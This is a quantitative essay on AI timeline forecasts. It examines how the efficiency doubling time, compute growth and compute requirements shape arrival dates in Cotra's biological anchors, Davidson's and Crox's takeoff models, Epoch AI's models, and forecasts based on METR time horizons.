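Efficiency's share of total growth, s = e / (p + e), determines how much an error in the doubling time changes the wait. A doubling time that is 1% longer lowers e by about 1%, which lowers total growth by about s%. The wait is inversely proportional to total growth, so it lengthens by about s%.

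In the central case, physical compute grows 4x a year and efficiency supplies half the total growth, so s is 0.5. Lengthening the doubling time by 10%, from 6 months to 6.6, then lengthens the wait by about 5%. If physical compute grows only 1.25x a year, s is 0.86 and the same change lengthens the wait by about 8%.

For large errors, the exact rule is that multiplying the doubling time by m multiplies the wait by 1 / (1 − s + s/m). With s = 0.5, tripling the doubling time from 6 months to 18 makes the wait 1.5 times as long, increasing it from 4.2 years to 6.2. The factor cannot exceed 1 / (1 − s), because growth in physical compute would eventually close the gap alone. The wait reaches this limit in the stress case with no further efficiency gains, where a 5 OOM gap takes 8.3 years to close if physical compute grows 4x a year and 52 years if it grows 1.25x a year. In the stress case with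 a doubling every 2 months, the waits are 2.1 and 2.6 years.

The share also grows as the doubling time shortens. With 4x physical growth and a 5 OOM gap, mistaking a doubling time of 19 months for 18 moves the arrival date by one month, while mistaking 4 months for 3 moves it by nearly seven months.

### How fast physical compute is growing

How long developers can keep scaling up determines which row of the table is closer to reality. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x and lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. The trend since early 2025 is less certain than the interval suggests, because developers have disclosed little about their largest models since then.

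Other measures of physical compute give slower growth. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4x a year through 2025, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also tracks the largest single AI data centre, whose capacity has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, with a plausible range of 2.3x to 5.1x. Sales of new AI chips, measured by computing power, have grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs that sales growth is slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

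The table shows how long a 5 OOM gap would take to close if physical training compute grew at each of these rates.

| If training compute grew as fast as | Yearly growth | Slow case | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs since 2020 | 5x | 5.6 years | 3.8 years | 2.6 years |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 4x | 6.2 years | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |
| The largest data centre | 3.3x | 7.0 years | 4.5 years | 2.9 years |
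| Sales of new AI chips | 2.5x | 8.4 years | 5.0 years | 3.1 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 13.4 years | 6.4 years | 3.6 years |

The choice among these rates moves the arrival date by about a year in the fast case and by nearly eight years in the slow case.

### What could slow it down

Leading developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In his example, if two developers with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they use about 80% of it within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5x a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, they would reach 80% in about three. After that, they could grow little faster than the industry.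 To keep growing 4x a year, they would need total capital spending on AI to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. He doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, since the stock of chips can keep growing for years on a flat budget.

Construction times could slow growth too. Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* lists how long each step takes: almost no time to rent chips, about half a year to buy them, one to two years to build a new data centre, two to three for a very large power plant, and four to five for a new cutting-edge chip factory. Every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and deploying its results, so investors who want to see returns before paying for the next increase wait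 longer each time.

On this reasoning, Epoch AI expects a trillion-dollar computing cluster in about 2035, although the trend in spending points to 2030. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion of compute in 2025, so a 2035 date implies that spending grows about 1.5x a year. If chips keep improving at 1.49x a year, physical compute would grow about 2.3x a year. The estimate is rough, and the delay for each tenfold increase could be as short as four months. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical.

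Growth in the size of the largest data centre looks more like it is pausing than slowing for good. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, in Memphis, until the second half of 2027. Two much larger sites should then return the record size to its earlier trend by early 2028.

Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs cannot keep lengthening indefinitely, because a developer who starts earlier has to use older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, a run of L years that must finish by a given date delivers effective compute proportional to L × exp(−gL), which is greatest when L =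 1/g. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, g is 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate. On current trends, developers would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit on run length depends on the efficiency doubling time. With the same rate of chip improvement, the best length is about 16 months in the slow case, 7 months in the central case and 4 months in the fast case. Runs therefore stop lengthening sooner when efficiency improves quickly, which slightly offsets the effect of those gains on the arrival date. Once runs stop lengthening, 5x growth in physical compute falls to about 3.6x unless developers add chips faster.

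Money is a weaker constraint in the short run than the sums suggest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind a computing expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders accepted the risk largely because Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic deploys more of the chips they supply, agreed to cover part of any losses. The riskiest $4.5 billion had no such guarantee and paid 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. Lenders may become more important as the expansion continues, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

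The leading developers' budgets show little sign of a slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converted OpenAI's internal spending forecasts into FLOP and found that growth would stay close to the historical rate until about 2028, then slow. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, estimates that the raw speed of frontier training systems grew about 3.55x a year from 2022 to 2026, and also expects a slowdown after 2028.

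### What the formula leaves out

If growth in physical compute slows around 2029, a forecast can't use a single growth rate for the whole wait. It has to add up yearly gains in effective compute, which shrink after the slowdown, until they equal the gap. Suppose physical compute grows 4x a year for three more years and 1.25x a year after that. A 5 OOM gap then closes in 11.7 years in the slow case, 5.0 in the central case and 2.8 in the fast case. The slowdown doesn't affect the fast case because the milestone arrives first. The debate about chip factories and power plants therefore matters mainly to people who expect slower efficiency gains.

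Efficiency gains may also run out. If only K more OOM of improvement are possible, then once developers reach that ceiling, physical compute alone must close the rest of the gap. The total wait is then (G − K) / p, which does not depend on the doubling time. With a 10 OOM gap, physical compute growing 4x a year and a ceiling of 4 OOM, the central and fast cases both give 10.0 years. The slow case stays at 12.5 years because developers reach the milestone before the ceiling. If physical compute grows only 1.25x a year, all three cases give 62 years. A low ceiling therefore makes the arrival date less sensitive to the doubling time and far more sensitive to hardware growth.

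Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Epoch AI uses 4 OOM as GATE's default, with a range of 2 to 12. It chose 4 because algorithms improved by about 4 OOM after 2014 and it judged another 4 more likely than not. GATE's documentation also includes an argument for about 12 OOM. Training a system with human-level abilities is assumed to take about 10^36 FLOP with current methods, while a person learns from about 10^24 FLOP of brain activity over 30 years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* also suggests about 12 OOM for software. A ceiling that high would change none of the waits in the worked table.

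In GATE, efficiency growth also slows gradually, in proportion to the OOMs left before the ceiling. Applying this to the 5 OOM gap with 4x physical growth and a 4 OOM ceiling lengthens the waits from 6.2, 4.2 and 2.8 years to 6.5, 4.9 and 3.8. The fast case is delayed the most because it uses up the available improvements soonest.

AI could instead speed up the research that produces efficiency gains. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a median estimate that fully automating AI research would make software progress 8 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32 times. If automation arrives when developers have closed 3 OOM of a 5 OOM gap, efficiency then improves 8 times as fast, and physical compute grows 4x a year throughout, the waits fall to 4.6, 2.9 and 1.9 years in the slow, central and fast cases. At least 80% of each wait comes before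 automation, so the doubling time before automation still largely determines when the milestone arrives, even if the later speed-up is enormous.

The formula also assumes that p and e are independent, which is probably wrong. In GATE, efficiency improves faster when developers spend more on research, and each further gain is harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues assume a closer link, with efficiency growth proportional to growth in the compute available for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale, which also suggests that p and e are linked.

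If efficiency growth were tied exactly to hardware growth, a hardware slowdown would cut both rates by the same proportion. Suppose physical growth falls from 4x to 1.25x a year. The waits for a 5 OOM gap become 38.7, 25.8 and 17.2 years for slow, middle and fast efficiency growth, compared with 16.8, 7.2 and 3.8 years if the two rates are independent. Every wait is about six times as long as before the slowdown, so the slow case still takes about 2.3 times as long as the fast case. If the rates are independent, the slowdown widens that ratio, and rapid efficiency gains can keep the arrival date early despite a chip shortage. They help much less if the rates are linked, so a forecaster needs to know how strong the link is as well as how fast efficiency is improving today.

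## Forecasts that start from a fixed compute requirement

The 5 and 10 OOM compute gaps in the earlier examples were illustrations. To get an actual date, a forecaster has to estimate the gap. Some forecasts do this by fixing the amount of compute it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of some base year. They then project when cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms will bring that amount within reach. Cotra's 2020 report is the best known of these forecasts, and it is old enough to compare its inputs with what happened.

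### A training requirement taken from the brain

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra shared the report for comment and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". She started from the premise that the human brain shows that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. That amount depends on what counts as the brain's training, so she made six estimates, which she called biological anchors.

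Three of the anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight, start from the brain's speed. Scott Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, goes through the arithmetic. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, although the Open Philanthropy study behind this figure gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17. Cotra assumed that an artificial system would need ten times as many, or 10^16. At about 10 operations per parameter, it would have 10^15 parameters, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Under the scaling laws of the time, training it would take about H × 10^30 FLOP.

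H is the horizon length, roughly the amount of data needed to judge whether a change to a model has made it better or worse, measured by the time a person would take to absorb that data. A model that answers questions about single sentences might need a few seconds, while one that learns to run a company might need years. Cotra used three ranges: up to 10^3 seconds, 10^3 to 10^6 seconds, and 10^6 to 10^9 seconds. Each step up adds three orders of magnitude to the compute requirement. According to Epoch AI, she considered horizon length her report's largest source of uncertainty.

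The other three anchors treat the brain's training more literally:

- The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 operations a second by the 10^9 seconds of growing up, which gives 10^24 FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-3 used. Cotra raised the median to 10^28, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's.
- The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system that ever lived. About 10^20 animals at a time, each performing 10^5 operations a second for 10^16 seconds, come to 10^41 FLOP. It assumes that all of them were nematodes, since larger animals add little to the total.
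- The genome anchor gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, and a long horizon.

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

### How the requirement becomes affordable

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

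She also expected better algorithms to reduce the requirement, at a different rate and with a different ceiling for each anchor. The table's last column shows how long efficiency would take to reach each ceiling at her assumed rate.

| Anchor | Weight | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Efficiency doubling time | Ceiling on gains | Years to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 23 |
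| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 2 OOM | 20 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 OOM | 30 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 OOM | 20 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 4 OOM | 27 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 OOM | 33 |

Epoch AI's summary rounds the short- and long-horizon requirements to 10^32 and 10^37 and swaps their weights. Cotra gave the smaller requirements lower ceilings because she thought they left less room for improvement. All six doubling times are longer than the slow case's 18 months.

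She acknowledged that these rates had little support. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten, quotes her as saying that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main input. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling for image classifiers. She also cited a 13-month doubling for commercial optimisation software between 1996 and 2017, and a colleague's reading of an older study of six fields, which suggested 13 to 36 months.

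Cotra then lengthened these doubling times. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers optimise directly, whereas nobody can directly optimise the compute needed to train a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Gains would have to carry over from other tasks, and might require progress on several problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She said many readers would want to change this adjustment, and some would shorten the doubling times instead.

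Cotra's biological anchors model gave transformative AI an 8% chance of becoming affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, reads the method as a way to set limits on the date.

### How the inputs compare with what happened

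In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's takeoff model, which builds on Cotra's, with Epoch AI's measurements. Astral Codex Ten uses his figures to assess both forecasts. In the table, the assumed growth rate for physical compute is the rate for effective compute divided by the rate for efficiency. The last column splits the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Epoch AI's estimate | Share of the shortfall |
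|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x | 77% |
| Physical compute | 2.8x | 3.6x | 23% |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x | 100% |

Effective compute grew each year by a factor about 3 times as large as the forecasters assumed, a gap of 0.47 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Efficiency accounts for 0.36 OOM of that gap. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices, and most of their error on physical compute came from ignoring the growing length of training runs.

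Cotra's adjustment explains less than a third of the error in efficiency. Hernandez and Brown's rate is 1.7x a year, so using it unchanged would still have left her well short of 3.0x. The larger problem was that Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency by the compute needed to match AlexNet, an easy target that, as Erdil and Besiroglu showed, made progress look slow.

The 3.0x is an uncertain estimate. Efficiency would account for 44% of the shortfall if it grew at the slow case's rate, 82% at the central rate and 91% at the fast rate. Cotra's rate is too low in all three cases. It would be too high only if something like Whitfill's most severe correction, which leaves gains of about 1.1x a year, were right. The comparison also tests only the forecast's inputs, since nobody can check the date until transformative AI arrives.

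Alexander argues that correcting efficiency alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's expectations. He puts the gap between GPT-3 and the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude (OOM), which allows a rough check with the arrival formula. The second column of waits applies Cotra's 3 OOM ceiling for the medium-horizon anchor.

| Inputs | Years from 2020, no ceiling | Years from 2020, 3 OOM ceiling |
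|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Efficiency corrected | 13.0 | 20.3 |
| Physical compute corrected | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Both corrected | 11.7 | 16.3 |

Without a ceiling, Alexander is right. Correcting efficiency moves the date from about 2042 to 2033, and correcting physical compute as well saves little more than another year. With the ceiling, correcting efficiency saves only 15 months, because the available gains run out in 2026 and physical compute has to close the rest of the gap. So the ceilings mattered about as much as the rate. They now look too low, since 2 OOM of gains at 3x a year would have ended in early 2024, and researchers measured further gains after that. (The first row is about ten years earlier than the report's median mainly because Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.)

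People have also disagreed about how much the requirement matters. Alexander says it matters little, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and the model's estimates barely change if only the most plausible anchor remains. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has called it the most important input, and says the median falls to about 2030 if he replaces Cotra's distribution with one he finds reasonable. These claims are compatible, because removing extremes from both ends leaves the middle where it was, while Kokotajlo moves the whole distribution down. Lowering the requirement by one order of magnitude makes the forecast 1.8 years earlier at Cotra's assumed growth rate, and about one year earlier at 10.7x a year. The debate over anchors therefore mattered more for forecasters who expected slow growth.

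Some early critics had noticed the report's weak points. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that its elaborate model depended on one or two inputs. He mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the thin evidence on efficiency only briefly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Such a breakthrough would suddenly reduce the compute requirement, which a steady doubling time can't represent. Alexander judged that none had appeared by 2026. He still credits Yudkowsky with the better forecast, because Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra expected, either because existing methods succeeded quickly or because researchers found new ones.

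### Single values where ranges belonged

Cotra provided a spreadsheet and a notebook so that readers could change her inputs, but her published distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn identified a cause in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He wrote that Cotra's model was too confident because it used single values for the efficiency doubling time and the rate at which computation gets cheaper, when both should have been distributions that change over time.

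In the twelve-OOM example, with physical compute growing 2.8x a year, no ceiling and an efficiency doubling time of about 32 months (Cotra's average), the milestone arrives after 21.6 years, so the chance of arrival within 15 years is zero. If the doubling time is equally likely to be 32, 16 or 7.6 months, the waits are 21.6, 18.0 and 13.0 years, and the chance of arrival within 15 years rises to one in three.

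Hobbhahn's version of the model had a median of 2036, 16 years earlier than Cotra's. He assumed that efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years. He also cut the computing speed the model needs by 1.5 OOM and moved weight away from the evolution and genome anchors, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from efficiency. His most aggressive version had a median of 2032. In that version, efficiency doubles every 12 months at the fastest, which is slower than Epoch AI's figure of 3x a year. In December 2023 he wrote that even this version now seemed too conservative.

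### What superforecasters' inputs did to the model

One comparison suggests that efficiency is a minor input. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts in related subjects. Some questions covered the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment and training efficiency on ImageNet. Rose Hadshar and the institute converted the superforecasters' answers into inputs for Cotra's model and left the rest of the model unchanged, including its compute requirement.

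With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, compared with Cotra's 46% by 2050. Of the replaced inputs, spending on compute accounted for the largest share of the difference, followed by the price of computation. As a check, Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' efficiency doubling time the way Cotra had lengthened hers, and the results did not change significantly.

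Spending moved the result most partly because the superforecasters were so pessimistic about it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, already more than the superforecasters expected for the largest run of 2024. The comparison therefore shows what would happen if spending almost stopped growing, which it did not. Similarly, efficiency mattered most in Crox's comparison because Cotra had been nearly right about spending but badly wrong about efficiency. Neither result shows which input will matter most in the future, since that depends on how uncertain each one is now.

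The weak effect of the efficiency adjustment is more surprising, because the doubling time usually matters more when physical compute grows slowly. Cotra's low limits on efficiency gains probably explain part of the weak effect.

Alexander got a similar result when he tried the spreadsheet in 2022. He shortened the efficiency doubling time to 1.5 years, about half of Cotra's, but also assumed that computing prices would fall more slowly, cut the spending limit from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth and changed the anchor weights. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065 because the other changes together outweighed the faster efficiency gains.

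### Crox's update of the takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model also starts from a compute requirement. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it sets the requirement in the same way as the biological anchors report, then adds the effect of AI speeding up research. The default requirement was 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which led to full automation of the economy in about 2040. Crox made two changes and ran the model with each change alone and with both.

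| Change | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates for physical compute and efficiency | late 2034 |
| New estimate of how much AI can already automate | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The growth rates alone bring the date forward by five or six years, and the automation estimate by about eight. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox's forecast of around 2030 also depends on the automation estimate.

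That estimate is much less certain than the growth rates. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks (range 1% to 10%), but admitted that this was hard to ground in data. In Davidson's model, going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them takes 6 OOM more effective compute. Crox put the leading models of the time at about 10^27 effective FLOP, so full automation would take about 2 × 10^32, 3.7 OOM less than Davidson assumed.

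These runs don't show how many of the five or six years came from efficiency, because the first change also raised physical compute growth. Crox describes that change as raising effective compute growth from 2.5x to 12x a year, while Alexander's table has 3.6x and 10.7x. Most of the difference is in physical compute. In Davidson's model, research inputs grow about 19% a year and each doubling of inputs doubles efficiency 1.25 times, so efficiency grows about 1.24x a year, close to the table's 1.3x. But the model's settings imply that physical compute grows only about 1.9x a year before improvements in chips, compared with 2.8x in the table. At the upper end, Crox used physical growth of at least 4x, compared with the table's 3.6x, and both have efficiency growing 3x. Efficiency accounts for a little over half of the shortfall on Crox's figures, compared with three quarters on the table's.

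The arrival formula can separate the effects that Crox combined. The next table starts from 10^27 effective FLOP at the beginning of 2025, with physical compute growing 4x a year and no speed-up from AI research.

| Requirement | Gap | Slow case | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 FLOP (Davidson) | 9.0 OOM | 2036 | 2032 | 2030 |
| 2 × 10^32 FLOP (Crox) | 5.3 OOM | 2031 | 2029 | 2027 |

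The forecast date differs by about six years between the slow and fast cases with Davidson's requirement, and by under four years with Crox's. Replacing one requirement with the other moves the date by two to five years. The forecast is about as sensitive to the disputed doubling time as to a judgement about how much work AI could do in 2024.

Crox's method has an advantage over Cotra's because its forecasts depend on future efficiency but not on past efficiency. Cotra fixed the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, so any error about efficiency since 2020 affects how far away the milestone seems today. Crox measured upward from current models, so an error about past efficiency changes his estimates of the current level and the requirement by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays the same.

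He also ran three scenarios in which several inputs changed together. In the conservative one, efficiency grows only 1.5x a year, the gap is 8 OOM and growth in physical compute slows sharply, so full automation arrives in about 2035. In the aggressive one, the gap is 4.5 OOM and that growth doesn't slow, so full automation arrives by the end of 2026, which no longer looks possible. In the central one, it arrives in 2027 or 2028.

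### Requirements taken from text and from the economy

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 model, uses a scaling law rather than the brain to estimate how much compute a language model would need before readers could not easily tell its scientific writing from an expert's. As a model's loss gets closer to the irreducible minimum, its text becomes harder to distinguish from human text, and a judge needs to read more of it to be sure. Epoch AI assumes that a human judge would need to read between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (pieces of words) to identify the writing of a transformative AI, a range chosen with the length of a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, in mind. It also assumes that people need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, so a model that could fool a person for the length of a paper would fool an ideal judge for only about 106 tokens. The scaling law gives the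 compute needed to reach that point.

Epoch AI treats the estimated compute requirement as a soft upper bound, because automating good reasoning may take less compute than imitating it word by word. It therefore moves each requirement two-sevenths of the way down towards 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so 10^32 becomes 10^30.

The Direct Approach does much of what Hobbhahn asked for, drawing a rate of efficiency growth for each of many simulations instead of using one doubling time. The baseline rate is Erdil and Besiroglu's 9-month doubling, with an 80% interval of about 5 to 15 months. The model multiplies this rate by a factor for how well gains in image recognition carry over to transformative tasks. The factor's median is about two-thirds, so Epoch AI made the same kind of downward adjustment as Cotra, but a smaller one. The model also caps efficiency, with a median cap of about 5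 orders of magnitude above the 2022 level.

Epoch AI's default settings give a median arrival date of 2029, with a 57% chance of arrival by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084. An earlier version of the settings gave a median of 2036. The median moved because of a few months of revisions in 2023, when Epoch AI updated its estimates of growth in spending and efficiency, changed its treatment of the compute requirement and fixed a bug. Epoch AI does not present any of these dates as its considered view, and says that simple extrapolation can exaggerate the chance of very long timelines.

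GATE, Epoch AI's later economic model, replaces the single requirement with a gradual increase in automation. Below some level of effective training compute, AI automates no additional tasks. Above it, the automated share rises linearly with each OOM until AI can do every task. Developers can also substitute compute used to run a model for compute used to train it. If two OOM of runtime compute replace one OOM of training compute, running a model 100 times longer on each problem lowers the training requirement tenfold.

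The efficiency doubling time in GATE is a result of the model, where Cotra treated it as an input. Epoch AI writes the growth rate of software efficiency as

g = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is the current level of efficiency and I is investment in research. The exponent λ is less than one if researchers get in each other's way, φ measures how much harder each new gain becomes, and θ is set to match today's observed growth. A wrong estimate of the current doubling time affects the forecast through θ, but its influence fades. While efficiency is far below its ceiling, its growth rate settles at λ/φ times that of investment, whatever the starting rate was.

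If λ/φ is 1.25, the value Crox kept from Davidson's model, research inputs must double every 22.5 months (1.4x a year) to sustain the slow case, every 7.5 months (3x a year) for the central case and every 3.75 months (9x a year) for the fast case. Even the compute used in frontier training runs has grown only about 5x a year since 2020, so the fast case would be hard to sustain for long unless AI systems did much of the research themselves.

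## Forecasts calibrated to measured capability trends

Cotra, Davidson and Crox each had to estimate how much effective compute some future AI system would need. Other forecasters get that number by measuring how AI abilities have grown with effective compute and extending the trend to the ability they care about. An error in the efficiency doubling time then has much less effect on the arrival date, as long as physical compute keeps growing at its recent pace.

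### From a trend to a compute requirement

Most of these forecasts use a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures it with software tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours. Whitfill and colleagues note that the 50% horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025.

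The simplest forecast extends this line through calendar time until it reaches the horizon a milestone requires. It needs no estimate of compute or efficiency, but it can't show what happens if either starts growing at a different rate. The AI Futures Project's model, which it released in December 2025 and described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, therefore puts effective compute between the date and the horizon. Its main arrival milestone is the automated coder, AI that can replace a laboratory's whole coding staff. The developers date it in four steps:

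1. They simulate how effective compute would have grown if only humans had done the research, which gives each past release date a level of effective compute.
2. They plot time horizon against effective compute instead of against the date.
3. They extend that trend to the horizon they think an automated coder needs, and read off the effective compute at that point.
4. They simulate the future growth of effective compute, including slower growth in chips and staff and some help from AI, until it reaches that level.

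Brendan Halstead, one of the developers, said that the horizon has no other purpose in the model. Biological anchors could supply the same number, and he would have liked to try them for comparison.

### Why an error in the efficiency rate cancels

Suppose the time horizon must double D more times to reach the milestone, and has been doubling h times a year. Over the same period physical compute has grown by p OOM a year and efficiency by e OOM a year. Each doubling of the horizon has therefore taken (p + e) / h OOM of effective compute, so

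compute gap = D × (p + e) / h

If physical compute and efficiency grow by p′ and e′ OOM a year from now on, the arrival formula gives

years to the milestone = (D / h) × (p + e) / (p′ + e′)

While both inputs keep their recent pace, the last fraction equals one and the wait is D / h, which does not depend on the efficiency rate. A forecaster who overestimates that rate overestimates both how much more effective compute the milestone requires and how quickly developers will gain it, and the two errors cancel. Cotra's method derived the requirement from the brain, so nothing offset an error in the future efficiency rate.

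For example, a horizon of 16 hours that doubles every 4 months would need seven doublings to reach a milestone of 2,048 hours, about one working year. Physical compute has been growing 4x a year. In the last two rows, its growth immediately drops to 1.25x a year.

| | Slow case | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute gap | 1.9 OOM | 2.8 OOM | 4.2 OOM |
| Wait if both inputs keep their pace | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
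| Wait if physical growth slows and efficiency growth does not | 6.3 years | 4.0 years | 3.2 years |
| Wait if efficiency growth slows in the same proportion | 14.5 years | 14.5 years | 14.5 years |

The efficiency doubling time affects the forecast again when physical compute growth slows and efficiency keeps improving. Developers then lose the largest share of their growth if efficiency doubles slowly, because hardware was supplying most of that growth. If efficiency growth depends entirely on compute growth, the doubling time again has no effect on the forecast, but the wait is six times as long.

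The AI Futures Model's documentation supports the cancellation. The developers use an assumed efficiency path to convert dates into effective compute, then a similar path to convert effective compute back into a date. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who posted notes on the model, found that the time until the automated coder was very sensitive to three inputs, all about the horizon trend. He listed the rate of software efficiency growth only among the inputs that affect takeoff after that point.

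Since August 2026, the developers have displayed progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks, which makes the same property easier to see. They tie the index to effective compute so that it rises at today's observed rate of 15 points a year. A higher estimate of the efficiency rate therefore means fewer points per order of magnitude of effective compute, but the same number of points a year.

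The cancellation is incomplete because the model assumes a slowdown. According to METR, the model's physical compute grows 2.6x a year before 2029, roughly 2x around 2030 and 1.25x by 2058. If efficiency growth stayed constant, the slowdown to 2x would make each horizon doubling take 23% longer in the slow case, 13% longer in the central case and 8% longer in the fast case. At 1.25x, doublings would take 107%, 45% and 24% longer. The efficiency rate therefore matters little for forecasts of the late 2020s but a good deal for the late tail.

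Forecasts also depend on when AI starts doing some of the research. The AI Futures Project found that its own model had handled this incorrectly. In the first step above, the project had assumed that present progress was no faster than human researchers alone would have managed. As AI began to help, that assumption understated the effective compute behind the observed horizons, but the forecast of future growth included the help, so the model predicted the automated coder too early. If AI had made efficiency grow 20% faster than in the central case, for example, the forecast wait would have been about 9% too short.

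### How much a compute slowdown could delay the trend

Whitfill and colleagues derived a forecast that doesn't need the efficiency rate at all. In their model the time horizon Y is some function F of effective compute, which is training compute C times algorithmic quality A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which take compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

This has the same form as GATE's equation for software efficiency, with experiment compute as the only input. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as φ did there, and algorithmic quality again settles into growing λ/β times as fast as the input. If experiments and training keep the same shares of research compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is

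(return to effective compute) × (1 + λ/β) × (growth rate of research compute)

Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at constant rates since 2018 or 2019, which implies that the return to effective compute was constant too. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. The model leaves out research labour, so it rules out a rapid feedback loop in which AI researchers improve algorithms without more chips. When an appendix adds human staff to the model, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

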